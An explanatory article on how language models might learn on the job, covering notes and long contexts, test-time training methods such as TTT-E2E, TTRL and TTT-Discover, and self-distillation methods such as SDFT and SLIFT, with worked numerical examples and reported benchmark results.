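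Summaries lose detail because it's hard to predict what a later session will need. "Fixed the date bug" is a fair summary of the hotel agent's work on Monday, but it leaves out the fact about UTC that Thursday's report depended on. Letta proposes that agents use idle time to reorganise their memories, looking for contradictions and drawing general lessons from particular events. Keeping every entry also causes problems, because old notes go out of date, as the one about UTC would if the hotel's database switched to London time.

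Models can also struggle to combine many related facts in a long context. O'Neill's models could usually combine two facts, but Patel told Amodei that people notice models getting worse at using their whole context as it grows very long. Amodei suggested this may happen when a company trains a model on shorter contexts than it offers users. He said that lengthening contexts is an engineering problem that needs no new research.

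### The case for long contexts and better notes

Amodei argues that broad training already gives a model wider knowledge than any employee has, and that in-context learning can supply the details of a particular job. He describes in-context learning as a slightly weaker and shorter-term version of human learning on the job, and points out that a person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens. In February 2026 he said that the two together "may just be enough" for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", though he wasn't sure. Anthropic was also working on having a single model learn on the job, and he saw a good chance of a solution within a year or two.

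Amodei's main example is programming. A new engineer might take six months to understand a company's code, but a model can read the code into its context and start work. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of earlier work. His video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's preferences. Amodei answered that a model could study past edits, read what viewers say online and ask the staff questions. Much of this disagreement is about how often the knowledge that matters in a job is recorded. A model can check the hotel's database to confirm that it uses UTC, but there may be no record of why an editor cut a particular joke.

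*When Memories Get Good* separates two things people want from continual learning: information about a particular job and greater general ability. Notes can supply the information, while new models, released every few months, supply the ability and inherit the notes. The essay estimates how long the space for notes would last. If a model has a million-token context and reserves half for the current task, 500,000 tokens remain for notes. Ten tasks a day, with 1,000 tokens of notes each, would fill that in 50 days. Most notes could be much shorter and point to documents outside the context. If that cut the total to 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days.

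The essay attributes today's poor notes to a lack of skill. To write a good note, a model has to guess what a fresh copy of itself will already know. The author suggests training this skill by having one copy write notes and rewarding it for how well other copies perform with them. Most of the test tasks would resemble the original, but about 10% would be unrelated, so that models also learn when to ignore a note. The author has not tried this. The storage estimate is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model may use a note poorly even if it fits in the context.

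### Patel: learning has to reach the weights

Patel still holds his 2025 view that the lack of learning on the job is a major bottleneck. In his 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he rejects the argument for long contexts. He argues that an AI can't practise building a business or winning an election thousands of times in a simulator, so it has to learn from scarce real experience, most of which appears only after release.

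Patel then argues that context is a poor place to keep that experience. In Llama 3 70B, each token adds 320 kilobytes to the KV cache, so a million tokens would need about 320 gigabytes. Training stores about 0.075 bits in the weights per token of training text, about 35 million times less. Patel thinks this compression helps people and models form general ideas instead of just recalling details. He also doubts that notes can pass on a skill. He compares relying on them to having a saxophone student try the instrument once, write down what went wrong and hand the notes to another beginner.

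The memory figures are a good argument against keeping all raw experience in the context, but a much weaker one against short notes, and Patel himself mentions techniques that shrink the cache. The saxophone comparison is also too pessimistic for most jobs. A model that reads notes about a company's software can already program, so it is more like an experienced saxophonist reading advice about an unfamiliar piece. The comparison fits better when the model learned little of the skill in pretraining.

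Patel accepts that learning in the weights also has a serious problem, because gradient steps need far more data than one user provides. He imagines that by the end of 2027 an AI might work alongside someone for a week and then, if the person approves of the work, train what it learned into its weights. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, named unsolved continual learning as one reason superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036, though he thought this outcome unlikely.

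### Byrnes: imitation does not teach a model to keep learning

Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, discusses a more demanding kind of learning, in which each new concept builds on earlier ones. His examples include AlphaZero, which mastered board games by playing against itself. Suppose a language model learns to imitate a game-playing program while that program improves over a million steps by changing its weights. The model's own weights are frozen after training, so to keep improving as the program would, it would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes using only its context.

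Byrnes thinks imitating a long learning process through context alone is hopeless in practice, and that the only way to get the result of a million learning steps is to run them. He grants that in-context learning can mimic a few steps, and that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could mimic them all. In his view, a model could imitate a person as they are today, or as they are after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but not the month of learning in between.

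Byrnes illustrates the limit with a thought experiment in which every trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, is removed from a model's training data and several textbooks on the subject are put in its context. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. To understand eigenvectors, it must first understand matrices, but while it processes one token, information passes through its layers only once, from first to last, which leaves few steps for building one concept on another. A human student's brain changes as she studies the same books, so in a few weeks she can understand a page that meant nothing to her at first.

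One commenter replied that a model can get around this limit by writing down what its last layers work out, so that its first layers can read it at the next step. The KV cache could hold the new concept and serve much the same purpose as changed weights. Reinforcement learning, unlike plain imitation, could also reward explanations that the model can easily use. Byrnes answered that the model would still have to make sense of such an explanation from scratch at every token, as it would with another page of a textbook. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at this, but thought that more training might fix it and that automating AI research may not require such deep new concepts.

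Byrnes's answer is a prediction, because nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when he wrote in March 2026. It matters less for ordinary work than for science. The hotel's agent needed one new fact and already had every concept required to use it. Byrnes's argument gives little reason to doubt notes of that kind, but strong reason to doubt that notes alone would let a model spend decades inventing new fields. He expects that someone will eventually build an AI system that learns continually, and that it will do so by changing its weights.

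## How does a model train itself while it is working on an input?

In Byrnes's example, a student comes to understand linear algebra because her brain changes as she reads. Test-time training gives a model a limited version of this ability. The model takes gradient steps while it works on an input, so the weights that process the end of a long document differ from those that processed its beginning. Researchers use this in two ways. A model can compress a long text into some of its weights, so it doesn't have to keep it all in memory. Or it can make many attempts at one hard problem and train on the results until it finds a good solution.

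The reason for both is that a frozen model has to be ready for every possible input, while a model that trains during use only has to become good at the one it receives. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to methods from the 1970s that fitted a separate, simple model for each new case, using the known examples nearest to it.

### Storing a text in fast weights

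A standard language model is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The attention layer brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP then processes each token separately. For every token, the attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called a key, a value and a query. The value holds information, the key acts as its label, and the query represents the kind of information relevant to the current token. The layer compares the current query with all the earlier keys and draws mostly on the values whose keys match best.

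The KV cache holds the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so a model with full attention can look up almost any detail. But the model must compare each new token with every earlier one, which takes about ten times as much work at token 100,000 as at token 10,000.

Fast weights replace this growing cache with a table of fixed size, W, which learns to produce each value when multiplied by its key. If a contract sets the deposit at £900, the key might stand for "the deposit" and the value for "£900". When the deposit comes up again, the model computes a similar key, and multiplying it by W gives roughly the value for "£900". The fast weights change with every text, while the slow weights, which compute the keys and values, stay fixed during use.

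The update rule comes from the squared error between what W produces and what it should produce:

L(W) = ½‖Wk − v‖²

The slope of this loss is (Wk − v)kᵀ, where kᵀ is the key written as a row, so that the product is a table of the same shape as W. With step size r, the gradient step is therefore:

W ← W + r(v − Wk)kᵀ

The term v − Wk is the current error. If W already gives the right value, nothing changes.

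Suppose W has one row and two columns, starts at (0, 0) and learns with r = 1. The first key is (1, 0) and its value is 2. W returns 0 for this key, so the error is 2. The update changes W to (2, 0), which returns the correct value. With r = 0.5, W would have become (1, 0) and returned half the value. If r is 1 and the next key is (0, 1) with a value of 5, W becomes (2, 5). Both pairs are now correct because the keys are orthogonal, so the second update doesn't change what W returns for the first key.

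Now suppose the second key is (0.6, 0.8) instead, with a value of 2.2. W = (2, 0) returns 1.2 for this key, so the error is 1 and W becomes (2.6, 0.8). The new pair is correct, but the first key now returns 2.6 instead of 2, which is catastrophic forgetting within a single document. A table with two columns has room for only two completely unrelated keys. Real tables have thousands of columns, but long documents have far more tokens.

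The rule is also slow, because each step needs the result of the one before, and AI chips are fast only when they can do many calculations at once. Most systems therefore process a chunk of text with the same weights and then apply all the chunk's updates together. But this can make W overshoot when a pair repeats. If the pair (1, 0) and 2 occurs five times in one chunk, the system measures all five errors against the old W, and together they push W to (10, 0). A step size of 0.2 would fix that, but then if the pair occurred only once, W would return 0.4 instead of 2.

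Tandon and colleagues call the training of W to link keys with values key-value binding, and they place two well-known designs, Titans and Nested Learning, in this family. In both, the memory learns while the model reads, and its loss measures how well it links keys to values. The memory can also be a small neural network instead of a single table. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) builds on Titans and other work to give the memory momentum and decay:

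M ← βM + rG

W ← γW + M

G is the basic update, (v − Wk)kᵀ in the simplest case. M is a running total of recent updates, so a surprising token keeps affecting W for a while. The decay factor γ makes old entries fade. If γ were always 0.99, the direct effect of an update would shrink to 37% after 100 tokens. The model instead computes r, β and γ for each token, which lets it keep some information longer.

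Using the same momentum and decay for a whole chunk, instead of setting them for each token, cut accuracy from 95.4% to 6.8% in a test of finding one item hidden in an 8,000-token text. The best version was still weaker than full attention at exact recall, averaging 43.6% compared with 53.3% on three tests of extracting facts from documents.

### End-to-End Test-Time Training

Tandon and colleagues' own method, TTT-E2E, drops the key-value target and trains the fast weights with the same next-token loss as pretraining, so the text itself supplies the right answers. Training during use, called the inner loop, has four steps:

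1. The model reads about 1,000 tokens and predicts each one from those before it.
2. It computes its average loss on these predictions.
3. It takes one gradient step on the fast weights.
4. It reads the next 1,000 tokens with the new weights.

A text of 128,000 tokens therefore produces 128 gradient steps. The attention layers attend to only the last 8,000 tokens, and earlier tokens can affect the model only through the fast weights. This window has to be at least as long as one batch, because the fast weights haven't yet learned from the current batch.

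Only the MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks change. Each of these blocks also has a second MLP that stays fixed, to preserve what the model learned in pretraining. In a 24-layer model, updating one or three layers gave too little storage for long texts, while updating 12 worked about as well as updating six.

An ordinary pretrained model is a poor starting point for this because pretraining optimizes the weights to predict well as they are, rather than after further training on an input. TTT-E2E therefore adds an outer loop before release. The outer loop runs the inner loop on each training text, as if a user had just supplied it, and measures the loss along the way. It then adjusts the starting weights to lower that loss. This requires a gradient of a gradient, since the starting weights affect the loss partly through the inner loop's updates.

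Ordinary training and the outer loop can choose different starting values for a weight, because the outer loop measures the loss after the inner step. Suppose there is one fast weight, w, and two equally common kinds of text, with losses (w − 1)² and 4(w + 1)². Ordinary training minimises the average loss before any update, which gives w = −0.6 and an average loss of 1.6. One inner step of size 0.125 then lowers the loss to 1.44 on the first kind of text and 0 on the second, an average of 0.72. The outer loop chooses w = 1, where the average loss is 8 before the update but 0 after it, because the first kind of text needs no change and one step on the second kind moves w to −1.

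In an early experiment with a very simple network, inner-loop training from ordinary starting weights barely helped. With starting weights from the outer loop, the same network did almost as well as one with full attention.

The main test used models with 3 billion weights and texts of up to 128,000 tokens. At that length, TTT-E2E had a lower average loss than full attention, by about the same margin as on shorter texts. Two other designs with fixed-size memories, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, did worse relative to full attention as texts grew longer. In a smaller test on 8,000-token texts, a model with 760 million weights had a loss of 2.805 with TTT-E2E and 2.827 without it. The difference means that the model typically gave the correct token about 2% more probability with TTT-E2E.

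Most of TTT-E2E's advantage over full attention came from tokens near the start of the text, and some of it appeared within the first 1,000 tokens, before the fast weights had changed. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights do better there because they only have to suit the next batch, while a frozen model's weights have to suit the whole text. Part of the lower average loss therefore comes from specialised starting weights rather than from learning from the text. The two models were almost equal near the end of the text, which is still a good result for the fast weights because TTT-E2E's attention layers could no longer see the first 120,000 tokens.

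TTT-E2E also processed a 128,000-token text 2.7 times as fast as full attention on an Nvidia H100 chip, because its time per token does not grow with the length of the text. But each step of its initial training took 3.4 times as long as with full attention at 8,000 tokens, the length used for most of that training.

The method fails badly at exact recall. In one test, the researchers hid a passkey in a long text and asked the model for it. At 128,000 tokens, a model with full attention found it 99% of the time and TTT-E2E found it 6% of the time. A model with the same 8,000-token window and no test-time training found it 7% of the time. The window covers about 6% of the text, so TTT-E2E seems to have found the passkey only when it was still inside the window. A random passkey doesn't help predict the rest of a book, so next-token training is unlikely to store it. In the accounts office,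 these fast weights might pick up the general style of a supplier's invoices and still lose an account number from the first page.

### Adding test-time training to a released model

A developer has to plan for TTT-E2E when training a model because of the outer loop. Three other methods start from existing models: In-Place TTT (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *In-Place Test-Time Training*), TTT-NTP (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026, *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*) and query-only TTT (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Let's (not) just put things in Context*).

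| Method | Weights that change during use | What they learn to predict |
|---|---|---|
| TTT-E2E | MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks | The next token, judged at the network's final output |
| In-Place TTT | The last table of weights in selected MLPs | A learned mix of nearby tokens, including upcoming ones |
| TTT-NTP | The same tables | The model's own internal state at the next token |
| Query-only TTT | The tables that compute queries | The next token, in short samples of the text |

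In-Place TTT reuses part of the existing network as fast weights, so it needs no new memory layer. It also changes the update rule to W + rvkᵀ, leaving out the −Wk term that corrects for what W already stores. The updates no longer depend on the current W, so a chip can compute them for all chunks at once and add them up.

The method also changes what the memory stores. Many earlier systems derived the value from the same token as the key, while this method uses the text that follows. Suppose a report introduces "Dr Okafor" and "Dr" appears again 50 pages later. If the memory linked "Dr" with the token after it, "Okafor" becomes more likely, whereas linking "Dr" with itself would not help predict the name. Feng and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model.

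A released model needs preparation before In-Place TTT works on it. Feng and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B on about 35 billion more tokens, and gave a comparison model the same training without fast weights. On RULER, a set of artificial long-text tasks, their model scored 78.7% at 64,000 tokens against 74.3% for the comparison model, and 77.0% against 74.8% at 128,000. It was slightly worse at 4,000 tokens. In-Place TTT also did less well in a later comparison by Ouyang and colleagues.

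TTT-NTP keeps the same fast weights but changes the target to the internal state that the same layer computes for the next token. That state reflects everything the model has processed up to that point. TTT-NTP also restores error correction when the model is in use. After the model processes a prompt, the system finds the single change to W that best fits up to 8,192 of the prompt's tokens together, with a penalty on large changes.

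Adding up the updates from repeated keys can push W much too far, and the joint fit prevents this. When Ouyang and colleagues applied the whole prompt's updates at once without the fit, Llama-3.1-8B's average RULER score fell from 55.8% to 12.6%. With the fit, it rose to 59.7%. Across four models, the fit improved on the released version by 2.9 to 4.1 points. On questions about real long documents, Llama's accuracy rose from 25.6% to 31.2%, which is only 12 more correct answers out of 215.

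Query-only TTT addresses a different failure, in which the text is still in the KV cache but attention cannot pick out the relevant part. Attention gives each earlier token a score and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. If the right token scores Δ higher than each of m irrelevant ones, its share is

1/(1 + m e^(−Δ))

If the right token's attention score is 5 higher than that of each of 100 irrelevant tokens, it gets 60% of the attention. With 100,000 irrelevant tokens, the same lead gives it 0.15%, and the lead would have to grow to about 12 to restore 60%. Bansal and colleagues call this score dilution. They argue that letting the model write out more reasoning is a poor remedy, because the model generates each new token with the same attention and is just as likely to miss the evidence.

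The model reads the text once and stores the keys and values. It then takes 32 gradient steps, each on a random stretch of 128 tokens, and changes only the weights that compute queries. These steps can move a query closer to the relevant key. Changing all the weights would make the stored keys and values out of date, and a single such step over a long text takes more computation than generating a text of the same length.

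With Qwen3-4B, the method raised average scores by 12.6 points on parts of LongBench-v2 and 14.1 on parts of ZeroScrolls, two sets of long-document tasks. It also scored higher than having the model generate reasoning text with the same amount of computation. Gains were largest when the answer depended on finding scattered evidence and small for summaries, where finding the right passage is less of a problem. Ouyang and colleagues saw much less benefit on RULER, where query-only TTT changed four models' average scores by −4.7 to +0.6 points.

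### Practising on the problem at hand

The second kind of test-time training is meant for problems the model can't yet solve, so it needs practice material and some way to judge attempts. ARC puzzles supply both. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. In 2024, Akyürek and colleagues made altered copies of a puzzle's example pairs and trained the model on them before it answered. For instance, rotating all the grids gives new examples of a rule such as "fill every enclosed area". The examples come with their answers, so ordinary supervised training is enough.

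Tandon and colleagues also count AlphaProof as test-time training. AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, had a language model write easier variants of each problem, then used reinforcement learning on those variants.

Many questions come with no worked examples or any means of checking an answer. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used the model's own majority vote in place of a correct answer. TTRL, or test-time reinforcement learning, trains on all the questions in a test together, without their answers, and repeats this cycle:

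1. The model writes 64 answers to a question.
2. The system takes the most common final answer as the label.
3. An answer that matches the label gets a reward of 1, and any other answer gets 0.
4. Reinforcement learning on 32 of the answers updates the weights, and the new model answers next time.

On AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Its average over four tests rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell slightly.

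A model trained with TTRL can become more accurate than its original majority vote. On another mathematics competition, a smaller model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above that of its original majority vote. This is possible because the labels come from the model's votes, which improve as the model does. On the MATH-500 test, TTRL came close to reinforcement learning with the true answers.

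Some of the gain probably did not come from better mathematics. Before training, a small model scored lower on the easiest MATH-500 questions (25.9%) than on those of medium difficulty (36.3%), and its answers to the easiest ones averaged over 2,300 tokens. After training, it answered 71.2% of the easiest questions correctly, and its answers to them were 73% shorter. The model may mainly have needed to learn to finish and state its answers. On the hardest questions, where better reasoning should matter most, accuracy rose by 17 points, compared with 45 on the easiest.

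### How a vote can reinforce a shared mistake

At the start of training on AIME, the most common answer was right for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to how scattered the wrong answers were. Suppose the right answer is 7 and the model writes 20 answers: three are 12, one is 7, and the other 16 are all different and wrong. The most common answer, 12, becomes the label. The 16 scattered answers correctly get a reward of 0, so 80% of the rewards are right even though the label is wrong.

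That percentage overstates how good the reward is. In this example, training makes only the answer 12 more likely, and the single correct attempt gets no reward. TTRL can still work, because training on questions with correct labels may improve the model enough to change its majority answer on others. It works poorly when the wrong answers agree with one another. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time, and each round of training doubles the odds of the rewarded answer. The wrong answer's share grows from 60% to 75%, then 86%, then 92%, and soon almost none of the answers in the vote are correct.

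*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle and proposes checking answers with an outside tool, so that a wrong answer can lose the vote even when it is the most common. According to *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a majority vote also discards all information about minority answers, which on hard questions often include the right one.

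Taking more samples helps only sometimes. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of a wrong label. When the model's most probable answer is right, a small sample can still produce a wrong majority by chance, and a larger sample makes this less likely. When the most probable answer is wrong, a larger sample makes a wrong label more likely. Agreement among a model's answers is weak evidence that they are correct, because they all come from the same weights and can share the same error.

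### TTT-Discover: searching for one record solution

Scoring each attempt with a program avoids the voting problem. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) used such programs for problems where the aim is to beat the best known solution. One task was to write the fastest possible GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. The scoring program checked that each kernel gave correct results and then timed it.

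TTT-Discover trains a LoRA adapter on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. A run makes 25,600 attempts, 512 in each of 50 gradient steps, and costs about $500. Unlike in standard reinforcement learning, only the best solution matters, so a model that usually fails but sets one record is more useful than one that always does fairly well.

The training objective therefore gives most weight to the best attempts. In a group of attempts that began from the same point, an attempt with reward R gets the weight

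e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR) over the group)

If four attempts score 0, 0, 1 and 2 and β is 2, the best one gets 85% of the total weight. A larger β concentrates the weight further. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found no fixed β that worked well throughout, so the system adjusts β to limit the KL divergence each update would cause. A separate KL penalty discourages large departures from the original model.

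The system also keeps earlier solutions and builds on them. To choose a starting point, it gives each stored solution s a score:

Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T)/(1 + n(s))

Q(s) is the best reward the system has reached so far starting from s, or the reward of s itself if it has not started from s yet. P(s) is higher for solutions that rank higher, n(s) is the number of times the system has built on s or its descendants, T is the total number of attempts, and c sets how much the system explores. The second term keeps the search from spending all its attempts on one solution that scored well early.

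| Problem | Best human result | Frozen model, best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul kernel on an H100 chip, microseconds | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
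| TriMul kernel on an A100 chip, microseconds | 4,531 | 9,220 | 2,198 |

The Erdős problem is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size so that the differences between the sets' members are spread as evenly as possible. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which searches with frozen models, had lowered the bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924. TTT-Discover's further improvement was 16 times as large, though taking 25,600 samples from the same model, kept frozen, also beat AlphaEvolve. TTT-Discover did not beat AlphaEvolve's record of 0.9610 on the second autocorrelation inequality or the best human entry in a second kernel competition. It matched the best known results for packing circles into a square.

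The TriMul results are the most impressive, because repeated sampling from the frozen model fell far short of the human record. But the frozen model had no earlier solutions to build on, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weight updates. OpenEvolve, which reuses earlier solutions with frozen weights, also did worse than TTT-Discover on the mathematics problems, but many of its attempts ran out of context before they were finished.

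A scoring program also rewards only what it measures. The organisers of the kernel competition noted that the winning code stored some numbers at low precision. The rules allowed this, but it could cause errors in a full workload.

Later work trains a smaller part of the system. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains a small guidance model during the search to propose high-level changes. This takes less compute than adapting the much larger model that writes the solutions.

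### What remains after the task

Neither kind of test-time training produces lasting learning by itself, because the system normally discards the changed weights when the task ends. In-Place TTT resets its fast weights at the end of each document so that information from one text can't leak into the next. TTT-NTP restores the original weights after each answer. Yuksekgonul and colleagues treat the model trained with TTT-Discover as a means of finding a kernel or mathematical construction, which is the lasting product. A model trained so narrowly on one problem may be a poor choice for the next.

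A developer could keep the weight changes. Zuo and colleagues found that a model trained with TTRL on one test also improved on others, so its new weights could be useful afterwards. Tandon and colleagues mention a robot controller that learned from its own video stream and improved much more when its weights were never reset. That result may not carry over to deployed language models, because successive frames from one robot are closely related, while a language model's successive inputs may be on unrelated subjects and come from different customers.

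## How can experience be written into the weights between sessions?

A saved note carries a lesson from one session to the next but leaves the weights unchanged. Several methods published since 2025 try to write such lessons into the weights, most of them by self-distillation.

### One model as teacher and student

Self-distillation uses one model as both student and teacher, though the teacher may be a recent copy. The student gets only the user's request, while the teacher also gets a hint, such as a correction, a worked example or a list of lessons. In older methods, the teacher wrote answers for the student to copy. In newer ones, the student usually writes the answer, which makes the data on-policy and so tends to limit forgetting. The teacher then computes, at each position in the student's answer, how probable every possible next token would be with the hint in its context.

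Training then reduces the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

L(θ) = Σₜ KL(π_θ(· | x, hₜ) ‖ π_T(· | x, c, hₜ))

Here θ stands for the student's weights, x for the request and any conversation before it, c for the hint, and hₜ for the part of the student's answer before position t. The student's probabilities for the next token are π_θ, and the teacher's are π_T. The sum runs over every position in the answer. Training treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed, so a gradient step only moves the student towards the teacher.

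In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026), the hint is a user's complaint. The user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they had asked for only YES or NO. The system then adds this objection to the teacher's context and runs the original answer through both student and teacher.

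Suppose that, for the first token, both give YES a probability of 90% and NO 10%. The divergence there is 0, so nothing changes. After "YES", the student gives a comma 80% and stopping 20%. The teacher, with the objection in its context, gives the comma 5% and stopping 95%. The divergence at this position is

0.8 ln(0.8/0.05) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.95) = 1.91

If a gradient step brings the student to 50% for each, the divergence falls to 0.83. With enough steps, the student stops after "YES" even though the objection is no longer in its context. It may also give shorter answers to other questions that ask for one word, because the same weights produce them.

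This training is equivalent to reinforcement learning in which each token earns a reward of ln(π_T/π_θ). In the example, the comma earns −2.77 and stopping earns +1.56. A single score for the whole answer would not have identified the comma as the mistake.

### SDFT: learning from worked examples

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the lead researcher of *RL's Razor*, uses an expert's answer as the hint. In its method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the teacher's prompt contains the question and the expert's answer, then asks for a response in the model's own words, with its reasoning.

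This works only if the hint makes the teacher better. On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B was correct on 42% of requests without the expert's answer and on all of them with it. The teacher also stayed fairly close to the original model, with a KL divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by supervised fine-tuning on the same examples.

After each training step, SDFT moves the teacher's weights between 1% and 5% of the way towards the student's. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on three skills separately and measured its older abilities by its average score on six standard tests. The original model averaged 65.5.

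| Skill | New skill before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After SDFT | Older abilities after supervised fine-tuning | Older abilities after SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

SDFT caused one sizeable loss that the averages don't show. After the chemistry training, the model's instruction-following score fell from 74.3 to 66.8 with SDFT and to 35.3 with supervised fine-tuning. When one model learned the three skills in turn, it kept the earlier ones with SDFT, but with supervised fine-tuning it lost each skill as training moved to the next.

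SDFT also taught a model facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training data ended. The model answered 89% of questions fully correctly, against 80% with supervised fine-tuning and 91% for a model that had the right article in its context. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 98% against 80% with supervised fine-tuning. O'Neill's models were much worse at using facts written into their weights, but O'Neill wrote facts one after another, whereas SDFT trained on a whole collection. SDFT's teacher had a correct answer in its context along with the article. When the teacher had only the article, 75% of answers were fully correct.

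Another experiment trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before answering, on medical examples that gave final answers without reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and made its responses much shorter. SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7% and kept most of the length, because the teacher still reasoned in its usual way.

SDFT needs a model that can make good use of a hint. On the chemistry questions, a model with 3 billion weights learned less from SDFT than from supervised fine-tuning. SDFT beat supervised fine-tuning by 4 points on a model with 7 billion weights and by 7 points on one with 14 billion.

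### Learning from what users write next

Few users supply expert answers, but many complain, ask for a revision or point out a mistake. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the user's next message as the hint. They trained mainly on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, using 14,000 conversations from a subset that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback. These gave about 50,000 pairs of an answer and a follow-up.

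GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers in these conversations, so the training was off-policy. It raised the student's probability of producing tokens that the follow-up made more likely and lowered it for those the follow-up made less likely. As a check, training Qwen3-4B to copy the logged answers instead lowered its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended answers, from 37.9 to 18.9. Self-distillation on the same conversations raised that score from 37.9 to 46.1 but lowered the model's score on hard mathematics and coding prompts from 9.0 to 7.8.

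Every measured score for Qwen3-8B rose, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. Gains on two versions of Olmo3-7B were mostly smaller. When the researchers replaced the filtered conversations with randomly chosen ones, Qwen3-8B still improved slightly at open-ended answers and following instructions, but lost 0.6 points on the hard prompts.

Unrelated follow-ups seem to do little harm. In one example, a user asked for an email to a teammate and then wrote "What is 27*4?" The second message barely changed the teacher's probabilities for the email, so there was almost nothing to learn from it.

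The same method can adapt a model to one person. Qwen3-4B practised writing summaries for a simulated user who liked concise, casual text. A judge preferred its summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% after 200. When the simulated user's taste reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. In a longer test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences over 1,500 interactions without losing the earlier ones. Language models played both the users and the judges, and simulated users probably express their preferences more consistently than real ones.

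### SLIFT: limiting a lesson to the cases it fits

One message can contain several lessons that apply to different cases. Suppose the accounts model prepares a payment summary, and the manager replies that it counted the tax twice, asks for the total in bold and requests a letter to another supplier. Every summary should count the tax once, but bold totals are this manager's preference and the letter is a separate task. If training uses the whole message as one hint, the model may start bolding totals for everyone.

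Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, propose a method called SLIFT that separates these parts. A frozen copy of the model splits the message into single points and sorts each by its relation to the original request:

- A "Fix" is something every fully correct answer must satisfy, such as counting the tax once.
- A "Spec" suits the request, but a correct answer could leave it out, as with the bold total.
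- A "Null" is unclear, in conflict with the request or a separate task, and the model does not train on it.

SLIFT uses two adapters, the Generalist and the Specialist. The Generalist learns the Fixes by self-distillation. Its objective has a second KL term, with half the weight of the first, that keeps it close to how the original model behaves without feedback. The Specialist learns from the Specs. When a new request arrives, the Generalist drafts an answer. The Specialist receives only the request and the draft, and from these it judges whether to keep the draft or suggest a refinement that suits the case. If it suggests one, the Generalist revises the answer once.

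Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 15,000 examples from WildFB, another selection of WildChat conversations. They also ran Kleine Buening and colleagues' method on the same data, and it made the model worse on all three tests shown here.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Following instructions (IFEval) | Open-ended answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole follow-up as hint, original study | 83.9 → 85.0 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
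| Whole follow-up as hint, SLIFT study | 82.6 → 79.8 | 44.5 → 41.8 | 62.3 → 60.5 |
| SLIFT | 82.6 → 86.4 | 44.5 → 47.7 | 62.3 → 62.2 |

The second study used different conversations and trained only an adapter, so it isn't an exact replication. It still makes the original gains look fragile, because they were small. SLIFT's gains were also modest on real conversations. They were larger on MemoryBench, where a language model plays the user. Qwen3-8B's average there rose from 49.2 to 55.9 with SLIFT, compared with 49.6 for self-distillation from the whole message. Ministral3-14B improved from 49.8 to 53.2.

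Much of the benefit comes from separating the lessons. When Li and colleagues trained the Generalist on both Fixes and Specs, its instruction-following score was 82.9, about the same as the untrained model's. Without examples of when to leave a draft alone, the Specialist interfered too often and the score fell to 72.2.

### Training away from the user

A developer often can't train inside the place where the model works, such as a customer's private software. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, divide the work between the user's side and the developer's server:

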